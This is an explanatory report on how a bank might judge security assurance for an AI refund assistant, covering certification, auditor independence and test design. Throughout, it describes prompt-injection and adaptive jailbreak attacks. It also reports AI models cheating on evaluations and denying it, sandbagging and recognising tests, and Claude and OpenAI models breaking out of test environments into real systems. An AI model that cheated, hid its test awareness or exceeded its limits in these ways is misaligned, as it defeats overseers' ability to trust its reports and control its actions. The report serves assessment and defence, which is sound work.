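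The bank can also give the assistant new tools. If the assistant can change customers' email addresses, an attacker might redirect a security code and take over an account without asking for a refund. The September refund rate wouldn't measure this risk, however low it was.

Attackers can also learn something new. In that case, neither the supplier nor the bank has changed anything, so neither has an obvious prompt to test again. HITRUST's *Addressing the AI Security Chasm* points out that a control can still work as designed but no longer be enough. In 2026 HITRUST proposed changes to some of its requirements after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, because AI tools may help attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster.

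HITRUST also reviews threat reports to keep its requirements current, and says the AI certification's requirements address over 97% of the known attack techniques in its analysis. The figure does not measure the share of attacks that certified systems block.

### Who has to act when the facts change

The assessor has to reconsider a statement only when new facts emerge that could materially affect it. If the laboratory's software miscounted refunds in September, the verification is wrong and the assessor has to act. A new attack that criminals invent in January would not make the September count wrong, so the assessor would probably have no reason to reconsider the statement.

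A validation of the claim about 2027 is more exposed to later events, because it assumes that next year's attackers will resemble September's. A new attack in January would undermine that assumption, and the assessor should at least reconsider the validation. It can do so only if it hears about the attack, and it doesn't monitor the assistant unless the programme or a contract requires it to.

HITRUST ties its certificate to events more explicitly. Under its sample letter, the certificate is valid for a year if nobody gains unauthorised access to the assessed environment or its data and no significant change affects the company's ability to meet the criteria. If either condition fails, HITRUST investigates and may revoke the certificate. This protects the bank better than a one-off statement does, though the certificate remains in force during the investigation unless HITRUST decides otherwise.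 The letter also doesn't make clear whether a new refund tool would count as a significant change.

Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse without anyone having to decide. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies adjust models and software and users change their behaviour. Auditors should therefore state the assumptions behind each finding, along with the conditions under which it holds. If a key assumption fails, the finding should lapse automatically. For the refund statement, the conditions might be these:

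- The assistant is still version 3.1 and runs on the same version of the underlying model.
- Its instructions, tools and permissions haven't changed since the test.
- The payment system still rejects refunds above $100.
- Nobody has shown an attack that reliably produces unauthorised refunds.

Software could check the first three every hour and mark the statement as lapsed at the first check after a change. The last needs a person to follow security research and judge whether a new attack would work on this assistant. Automatic expiry would therefore work well for new models and tools, but less well for new attacks.

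It is hard to decide which changes should cancel the statement. If correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions is enough, the statement may lapse every week and the bank will learn to ignore the warnings. If only a "major" change counts, the supplier has a reason to call every change minor. Brundage and colleagues would match the checking to the speed of change, with periodic deep reviews of areas such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. They have the largest AI developers in mind, but the same approach would suit the bank's supplier. Each change of model could trigger a full retest, and software could compare the live configuration with the tested one every day. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are a step in this direction, although a supplier could change models the day after a test.

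### The expectation gap

Financial auditors use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers think an audit promises and what the auditor provides. An auditor who gives a clean opinion has concluded, with reasonable assurance, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Many readers take the opinion to mean that the company is healthy and that nobody is stealing from it. If the company collapses six months later, they ask why the auditor didn't warn them.

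Readers' ignorance explains only part of the gap between what they expect from an audit and what it provides. Some readers expect more than any audit could deliver, but auditors also sometimes miss what a competent auditor would have found, and auditing standards sometimes require less than the public could reasonably want.

AI security schemes' own marketing can widen the gap between what buyers expect and what the schemes' letters certify. HITRUST's web page *Robust AI System Security Assurance* says that "HITRUST proves AI systems are secure in practice." But in its sample letter, HITRUST calls the assessment a "critical data point" and tells organisations not to substitute it for a full risk management programme or their own oversight. The letter also says the assessment doesn't cover AI ethics, privacy or safety, including whether the system harms people.

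HITRUST also advertises that 99.62% of its certified environments were free of breaches. The figure covers certified environments in general, not just AI systems. Companies that seek certification may also be more careful to begin with, so the bank can't tell how much the certification contributed without a comparison with similar uncertified companies.

Clearer wording would correct some false expectations. If the bank assumes that the testers attacked the current version of its assistant, a line at the top of the statement giving the tested version and date would correct that. But if the bank expects a warning when that version changes, clearer wording isn't enough, and the programme would have to make somebody responsible for sending one.

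## Self-assessment and third-party validation compared

The bank's two-page statement could come from the supplier's own security department or from an outside firm. Most buyers would trust the outside firm more, and they would usually be right, because the supplier's staff know that their employer could lose the contract over a bad result. But the supplier's staff know the assistant better and can test it more often. For some questions, only the developer has the equipment to run the test.

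| | Self-assessment | Third-party assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually the code, logs, instructions and live system | Whatever the contract allows |
| Knowledge of the system | Deep, but testers may share the developers' assumptions | Shallower, but assessors may question those assumptions |
| Speed | Can retest soon after a change | Often takes weeks, including contracts and security checks |
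| Cost | Mostly the company's existing staff and computers | Fees, plus staff time to support the assessor |
| Method | Aimed at weaknesses the company knows about | Can include methods the company wouldn't have chosen |
| Incentives | A bad result can delay a launch or lose a sale | A bad result can lose a client |
| Publication | The company decides | Depends on the contract, which may give the company a veto |

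Suppose the supplier gives the assistant a new tool on Monday. The supplier's own team might rerun the 2,000 prompt-injection attempts by Wednesday, while an outside firm might still be waiting for log-ins. For small changes, the bank could reasonably accept the supplier's results, as long as an outside assessor has checked the method and later examines a sample.

The supplier's knowledge can also narrow its tests. The engineer who wrote the filter for PDF receipts knows which tricks it blocks, and may test only those. An outsider is more likely to ask what else the assistant reads, and then test the message line of an incoming transfer.

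### What outsiders do for frontier developers

The companies that build the most capable models have the most experience combining self-assessment with third-party validation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside work: independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing.

In an independent evaluation, outside teams use their own methods and reach their own conclusions. Outside teams tested how well GPT-5 could carry out cyberattacks, plan laboratory work and act alone for long periods, and whether it would deceive its overseers. Teams working on cybersecurity and biology tested it with and without its safeguards, because a safeguard that blocks a dangerous answer also hides whether the model could have given one. Several organisations were able to read the model's written reasoning, which might show that it was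 deliberately doing badly on a test.

In a methodology review, outsiders examine how the developer tested its model and interpreted the results. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey. OpenAI asked a panel of experts to work through their own biology scenarios with a version of its model that answers any request, however harmful. The experts scored how much it would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. Their scores are informed guesses, since experts can easily misjudge what a beginner would find difficult.

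The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, sorted outside work by purpose in August 2025. Applied to the bank's assistant, its three functions would look like this:

- **Confirmation** examines the developer's own assessment. An assessor might repeat some of September's attacks, ask whether they resemble what criminals do, or check that the supplier's conclusions follow from its results.
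- **Robustness** work tests the same safety claims in a different way. An outside firm might design new attacks, including some in Polish.
- **Supplementation** adds people or expertise to the developer's team. The firm might lend the supplier two prompt-injection specialists for a month.

A supplier that had bought only supplementation could truthfully tell the bank that it "worked with external experts", even though nobody independent had checked its results. Robustness work can also be less independent than it sounds, because the Forum lets internal assessors do some of it if they are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they examine.

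The Forum left it to a later publication to match these functions to established terms such as verification and validation. Confirmation seems closest to what an ISO/IEC 17029 assessor does, because it starts from the developer's own conclusions. Robustness work is mostly testing, and supplementation helps the first party. If a developer reports a "third-party assessment", the bank therefore has to ask which function it served.

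According to the Forum, assessors confirming a developer's results sometimes repeat a whole set of tests, but more commonly repeat only those with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of limited time, but an error in an unremarkable result may go uncorrected, leaving a weakness that attackers could exploit.

### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious person could train the model to reach "High" capability, as defined in OpenAI's policy on severe risks, in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Testing the model as released couldn't answer that, so OpenAI trained copies to be as dangerous as it could make them and measured their capabilities.

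Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the computing power and expertise for this test. An outside firm with much less of both might have failed to reach the threshold and reported a favourable result, even though a better-equipped attacker could have reached it. An independent test could therefore have been worse evidence here than the developer's own.

OpenAI instead asked outside assessors to review its work. Over several weeks, it gave them records of test runs and details of the training, and they made recommendations. Some of these changed the final training process. OpenAI then reported which recommendations it had adopted, and why it had rejected the others, in its research paper and in the system card, the public document about the model and its tests.

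That record is probably the most useful part for a relying party, who can see where the experts and OpenAI disagreed and judge OpenAI's reasons. Without it, OpenAI could have said that outside experts had reviewed its method even if it had ignored their most serious criticism.

The review still depended on tests that OpenAI had run. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a methodology review can't catch errors that appear only when a test runs. If a fault in the software had weakened the training, the assessors might have approved a sound plan without learning that OpenAI hadn't carried it out properly. The records of test runs reduced that risk, but rerunning even a small part of the training would have reduced it further.

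### Threats to impartiality

An outside assessor can also have reasons to favour the supplier. ISO/IEC 17029 lists the threats of self-interest, familiarity and self-review, which arise in different ways.

The simplest threat to a third-party tester's impartiality is self-interest. If a testing firm earns 60% of its income from one supplier, a bad report could put its staff out of work. The firm's managers can see that risk, so nobody at the supplier has to ask for a favour.

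Familiarity builds up more slowly. After five years of checking the same supplier, an assessor may accept an explanation from an engineer they like, even though they would have asked a stranger for the log file.

Self-review can mislead even an honest assessor. Suppose a consultant from the testing firm tells the supplier to count a refund only once the payment system marks it as completed. Two pending refunds then drop out of September's total. If the same consultant verifies the claim in November, they will probably apply the same rule and miss the two refunds. If they notice the mistake, they will have to tell the client that their own advice caused it.

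This is why ISO/IEC 17029 requires staff who helped to establish a claim to wait before assessing it. The same caution would apply to the gpt-oss reviewers, whose advice improved OpenAI's method. If OpenAI later wanted the final result verified, it should ask someone else, because these reviewers would be judging a method they had helped to shape.

### Who pays, and who approves publication

OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, either as money or by covering the cost of using its models. Some decline it. The company says payment never depends on the results.

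This rules out paying an assessor more for good news. It doesn't remove self-interest, because an assessor who is paid in full for a critical report may still worry about the next contract. Refusing payment doesn't completely remove self-interest either, because research groups want early access to new models and the developer decides who gets it.

The publication terms deserve more attention than the fees. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company has released illustrative excerpts from its contracts. In one, assessors may publish their work for research or education only if:

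- the use isn't commercial
- they don't disclose OpenAI's confidential information, unless it has given written permission
- OpenAI has reviewed and approved the publication in writing

Another excerpt defines confidential information to include the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Under these terms, an assessor who found a serious flaw in an unreleased model couldn't publish the finding without OpenAI's permission. They might also be barred from describing this restriction, although OpenAI has now published its wording.

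A third excerpt has looser terms. Most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets, and researchers can publish non-commercial work based on the publicly released version of a model. The bank would therefore need to know which terms a particular assessor had signed.

A company with a right of approval could use it to choose which findings the public sees. If a developer commissioned ten assessments and approved only the seven favourable ones, readers would get a false picture of the model even though every published report was accurate. OpenAI has given no sign of doing this, and it names reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, three organisations that test AI models, as work published after its review. But readers can't rule it out from published reports alone.

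OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. Both reasons are legitimate, because a detailed account of how to defeat an unreleased model's safeguards could help criminals, and outside assessors sometimes misunderstand a system. The company also argues that confidentiality lets it share more with assessors.

Neither reason requires giving the developer a veto over the whole publication. A contract could let the developer remove specified secrets and attach a reply within, say, 30 days, and let the assessor state that the developer had removed something. This would protect the developer's secrets without letting it suppress the assessor's conclusions. The bank can't rewrite OpenAI's contracts, but it can ask its own supplier whether the assessor was free to publish.

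### What happened when auditors stopped working for the companies they audited

The best evidence on these incentives comes from industrial pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Heavily polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

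Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 for a typical textile plant, so some auditors had presumably never taken all the readings. This happened despite strict rules. Auditors had to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could disqualify those who filed false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, which should have limited how familiar the two became.

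The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

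The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, engineers also visited a sample of those plants unannounced, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73% fell just below the limit, at three quarters of it or more, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

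The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, which would leave roughly 5% of readings falsely reported as compliant. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people. Plants also polluted less in response, and the dirtiest improved the most.

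The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay helped. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. For example, repeat readings help less if a plant can still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment helps less if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

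OpenAI's promise that pay never depends on results resembles only the fixed fee. OpenAI chooses its assessors, and its published terms don't provide for anyone to repeat a random share of their work. The bank can conclude that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. It shouldn't assume that 29% of AI security results are false, because textile plants in Gujarat differ from software companies in many ways.

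A group of banks could try a similar design by paying into a common fund, having someone other than the supplier choose the testing firm, and hiring a second firm to repeat a fifth of the tests. A small difference between the two firms' results, such as 12 unauthorised refunds against 16 in 2,000 attempts, could be due to chance, so it wouldn't show that either firm had been careless.

### Allegations of fabricated compliance reports

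A dispute that began in March 2026 gives some reason to doubt that professional auditors of security controls are safer from these pressures than pollution auditors, although much of it remains unproven. It concerns Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates.

In *Delve*, the anonymous critic DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that simply signed them. Chio (2026) reports in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the accusers also allege that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

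Delve's founders deny the accusations, calling them a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve also said independent auditors issue the final opinions. The start-up investor Y Combinator has parted with the company, but that doesn't establish what happened. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

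The similarity between the reports isn't proof by itself, because auditors reuse standard wording and customers of the same software may well have similar controls. Identical test results, or identical descriptions of systems that differ, would be much harder to explain. A buyer can make a rough check by asking an assessor for reports on two clients, with the names removed, and comparing the parts that should differ.

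The conflict of interest exists whether or not the accusations are true. In February 2026, before they appeared, the Journal of Accountancy warned that some firms were signing SOC reports within days or weeks. It added that people could question an auditor's independence if the auditor accepted unrealistic deadlines, or if a software platform that referred clients to the auditor promised those clients good results. The audit firm KPMG, citing a later article in the same journal, names undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats when auditors do business with such platforms.

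In these arrangements, the auditor may depend more on the platform than on any one client. A platform that sends an auditor 200 clients a year can replace that auditor if too many clients get bad reports. The bank should therefore ask who introduced the auditor to the supplier, as well as who paid.

### When an outside test harms someone else

Using an outside tester can also create security risks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Irregular, an outside partner, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration.

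Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew the connection was open. Either could have checked it before the tests or watched the logs during them. When two organisations share a test, each can easily assume the other has made it safe. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report hadn't noticed the intrusions.

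In-house testing carries this danger too. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. But outside testing adds a handover to a partner, whose systems the developer may watch less closely than its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its earlier security drive had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

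Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and later resumed them under new practices. By default, partners should now isolate tests from the internet and confirm the isolation before every evaluation. They should also tell the model what it may and may not do, and monitor it continuously so they can stop a test that exceeds those limits. The bank needs similar rules on a smaller scale. If September's testers had used the live payment system, each successful attack would have paid out real money, so someone has to confirm beforehand that the accounts are dummies.

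The aftermath also shows why a developer's first account of its own failure needs checking. In July, after searching about 141,000 test runs, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as their developers intend). It withdrew that judgment in September. Anthropic now believes the models explained away evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and says it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

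By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It found them while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently. Preparing for an outside review had exposed a gap in the company's own work before METR reported anything. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. An outside firm would have struggled to search on that scale without the company's help.

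Anthropic's agreement with METR allows METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Both sides must agree to extend it, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

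## Judging the security tests behind a statement

An independent, careful assessor can still confirm a claim that rests on a weak test, because the claim only has to be true. If the supplier declares that testers made 300 attempts and none produced an unauthorised refund, the assessor can confirm this from the logs. Unless the programme sets a minimum standard for the test, the bank has to judge for itself whether 300 attempts were enough and whether they resembled what a criminal would do.

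### What claim could the test support?

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report not only the score but also the claim they designed the test to support and their evidence that the result is valid. It sorts claims into three kinds. Each needs a different harness, meaning the software around a model during a test, such as its prompts, tools, memory and control logic.

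| Kind of claim | Example | Set-up it needs | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The underlying model can't carry out a cyberattack by itself | The tools, harness and budget that bring out the model's best performance | Those choices, the cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for real use |
| Safeguard | Attackers rarely get an unauthorised refund from the assistant | The strongest attack that the expected kind of attacker could credibly mount | The safeguards in place, the attack strategy, the harness and the attackers' budget |
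| Comparison | This assistant resists attacks better than a competitor's | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a set of harnesses fixed in advance | All of these, plus known limitations |

The supplier's refund claim is a safeguard claim, so the bank needs to know how strong the attack was, which a comparison test can't show. If a laboratory runs the same 500 attacks against ten assistants and the supplier's does best, the supplier can say that its assistant beat the other nine on those attacks. But all ten may be weak, and the best of them may still lose money every day.

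A test that supports one claim can mislead about another. In one set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate the measure it uses to compare them. The limit is reasonable for ranking models, but the results can't support a claim about the most a model could do for a criminal.

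OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models, and it asks them to use its own coding tool, Codex, as a minimum harness. But most of the advice in its playbook makes tests harder to pass, because a stronger set-up tends to reveal more dangerous abilities and more broken safeguards. The playbook doesn't settle how to test whether a model tends to misbehave on its own.

### How the harness and budget change results

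A model that loses track of its work during a long task may finish the same task in a harness that keeps notes and retries failed steps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges (simulated networks that a model tries to break into) when the harness preserved important facts from earlier in the session.

The token budget can matter as much. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in an AISI cyber range test improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. AISI also says performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million. The 59% is a maximum and doesn't give the starting point, so a reader needs the results at both budgets. A model that went from 10 completed steps to 16 would have improved by about that much, as would one that went from 20 to 32.

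AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a related experiment with Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which many criminals could afford.

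AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that the pattern may not hold for all software tasks. It has since tested models on seven benchmarks, including some in mathematics and healthcare. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates on these benchmarks rose by up to 25% with more computing time. Newer models gained the most, so a test with a limit on computing time that was generous two years ago may now miss much of what an attacker's AI can do.

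The attacker's budget is the one that matters to the bank. AISI and Irregular recommend calculating the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose the 2,000 attempts in September cost 50 cents each, or $1,000 in total, and 14 produced a refund. Each success cost about $71. A thief would profit if the refund limit were $100 but lose money if it were $50. The bank couldn't have learned from the success rate alone that lowering the limit could make the attack unprofitable.

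A change of harness can also look like progress. If the supplier reports that its rate fell from 1.5% in March to 0.7% in September, it may have improved the assistant or hired weaker attackers. METR faced this problem when it expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software. It tested models again under the new set-up, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that relatively little of the change in METR's estimates came from the software. The supplier could likewise run September's attacks against March's version of the assistant.

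### Scores that a model gains by cheating

Models sometimes find a shortcut to a high score, such as reading the answer from a file that the testers left behind. Evaluators call this reward hacking. It inflates capability scores, and removing it can lower them a great deal.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times, flags suspicious runs by software and by hand, and has several people review them before it corrects the scores.

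The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) calculated its time horizon in three ways:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success

METR considers none of these estimates robust, and its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It based its conclusion about the model's abilities partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. An assessor could truthfully verify that METR estimated 11.3 hours, even though METR doesn't consider that estimate robust. A relying party therefore needs the evaluator's reservations along with the score.

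Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested attempted to cheat in some cyber tasks. When AISI asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI relies on human review and on software that scans the full record of each run, but warns that the software may miss some cases.

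If September's laboratory used an AI agent as the attacker, the agent might have altered the test records to fake a successful attack, making the assistant look weaker than it is. This is another reason for the assessor to compare the test records with the payment records, which would reveal the fake.

### Contamination, refusals and broken tasks

**Contamination** means that a model has seen the test, or something close to it, in its training data or can find the answers during the test. Its score then partly reflects memory. A security test has the same weakness if the supplier trained its filter on the attacks that the testers later use. The problem can also arise after the first test. Suppose the supplier blocks each of the 14 successful attacks from September, reruns the same 2,000 attempts and reports no successes. The rerun shows that the fixes work against those attacks, but not how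 well the assistant would resist new ones.

The remedy is to improve a system with one set of material and test it with another. *Best Practice*, a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government institutes), suggests dividing test items into three sets: two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for adjusting the evaluators' set-up and 20–30% for the final test. The guide calls failure to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It covers automated tests of capability and leaves out red teaming, but the same reasoning applies to security tests. The supplier could repair its assistant using one set of attacks while the laboratory kept another set secret for the final test.

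**Refusals** make a model look less capable than it is if they are counted as wrong answers. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, reports that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused 35–90% of the items in two of its test sets but did very well on the rest. Scoring those refusals as wrong would suggest that the models knew little. In a test of the bank's assistant, the laboratory's attacking model might refuse to write some attacks. Like attempts that time out, those attacks never reach the assistant, so the laboratory shouldn't count them in the total.

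**Broken tasks** can make a score too low or too high. A missing file may make a task impossible, while a faulty scoring rule may reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. A configuration error once made one of AISI's cyber tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

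An assistant will pass a safeguard test if the attack task is impossible, even if its safeguards don't work. If the refund tool was disconnected in September, for example, every attack would have failed. The laboratory can check for this by requesting a legitimate refund through the same route. It can also run its attacks against an assistant with known weaknesses, and if that assistant passes too, something is wrong with the test.

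### When a model recognises the test

Artificial names or an unlikely situation may lead a model to suspect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model may then behave differently, so the test can be a poor guide to its usual behavior, just as a driver's speed beside a police car is a poor guide to their usual speed. If the model deliberately does badly, evaluators call this sandbagging.

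Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by leading it to believe that high scores might block its release or cause developers to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. But OpenAI's system card reports that in 52% of these samples, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. The figure was 0% when the model had no incentive to do badly.

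The model hardly ever underperformed, so the 52% is not a rate of sandbagging. It also comes from a single test, and the figure across all of Apollo's samples was 22.1%, compared with 17.3% for an earlier version of GPT-5.4. Awareness of being tested does weaken the evidence, because a model that answers honestly when it suspects a test might not do so when it suspects nothing. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence of substantially higher risk than in the models used for comparison, which is a narrower conclusion than "safe".

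A low rate of stated evaluation awareness isn't necessarily better, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. According to Forkast, Apollo warned that a fall in stated awareness could mean either that a model is less aware or that evaluators can see less of its awareness. A report that a model never mentioned being tested therefore provides little reassurance.

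This matters even if the bank's assistant has no plan to deceive. It might simply check refunds more carefully when the customer is called "Test User 7". Testers can reduce the risk by using realistic dummy accounts and mixing attacks with ordinary complaints. The supplier could also compare how often the assistant refuses refunds in the test and in the live service. A large difference would suggest that the test wasn't realistic enough.

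### What no successes in 300 attempts shows

Suppose the supplier's testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and doesn't affect the others, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

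The true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate as high as about 1%. The bank can quickly estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of attempts.

An attacker who can try repeatedly is likely to succeed even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of working. With *p* = 1%, the probability of at least one success in 200 tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^200, or about 86%. "No attack succeeded in 300 attempts" is therefore compatible with an assistant that most attackers could defeat if they were willing to try 200 times.

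| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of success in 200 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 18% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 5% |

The same uncertainty affects a test with some successes. For 14 refunds in 2,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.2%. The supplier met its requirement in the test, but the true rate could still be above 1%. Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends reporting such intervals for almost all evaluations. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The interval is 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

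These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts often aren't. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten different attacks, each repeated 30 times. The repeats show how reliably each attack fails, but the testers have tried only ten attacks. If those ten were a random sample of all the attacks a criminal might use, the upper bound on the share that work would be 26%, not 1%. The bank should therefore ask for the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of attempts.

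### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers also break the assumption of independence because they learn from each failure. A thief whose first message fails can use the assistant's reply to revise the next one. The chance of success can therefore rise with every try, even though it stayed at zero throughout a test with fixed attacks.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections in web content, shows how much more often attacks can succeed when the attacker can adapt. It tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed attacks and then with adaptive attacks that allowed up to 64 tries per task. The fixed attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks, and the adaptive attacks succeeded on 31% to 95%.

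Results for two of the agents show why the simple formula fails. The second row below gives the formula's prediction, which assumes that all 64 tries are independent and succeed at the original rate.

| | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 0.49% | 2.05% |
| Prediction for 64 independent tries | 27% | 73% |
| Result with up to 64 adaptive tries | 65% | 31% |
| Adaptive result for attacks that change something in the application | 29% | 8% |

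The formula underestimates the risk for GPT-5.5, presumably because the attacker learned, and overestimates it for Sonnet 5, probably because that agent resisted some tasks however often the attacker tried. A buyer who saw only the fixed attacks would choose GPT-5.5 as about four times safer, but an attacker who could adapt succeeded against it twice as often as against Sonnet 5.

The bank should focus most on the bottom row, because a refund changes something in the payment system. Many of the other attacks only changed the agent's answer, and they succeeded far more often. Averaging the two kinds would exaggerate the risk of theft and understate the risk of customers getting false information.

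Adaptive attacks can also change the results for products meant to stop prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low attack success rates on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. *RAISED* (2026) proposes another defence. Its researchers ran an adaptive attack tool against it, but in most configurations the tool never had a successful attack to learn from. Rather than report this as resistance, they wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claim to fixed attacks. A supplier that reports a failed adaptive attack should show that the same attack method can succeed against another target.

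*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) makes such a comparison by testing nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was ordinary software that checked each answer for secrets before the user saw it, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The formula would put the upper bound on the leak rate at 0.02%, but this is only a rough guide because the attacks weren't independent. The same attacker's success against all the other defences is more persuasive evidence. The bank's closest equivalent is a refund limit in the payment system, which works even if an attacker fully controls what the assistant writes.

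### What repeated expert attack adds

Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts, but they explore only what their designers built them to. Human experts can notice an odd reply, form a theory about the safeguard and spend hours testing it. Their work is better measured by time to the first success than by successes per thousand attempts.

AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, meaning a single method that gets around them for many different requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. An attacker has to develop such a method only once, so even if the first success takes six hours, the next hundred attacks may take minutes. No average success rate would have predicted that change in speed.

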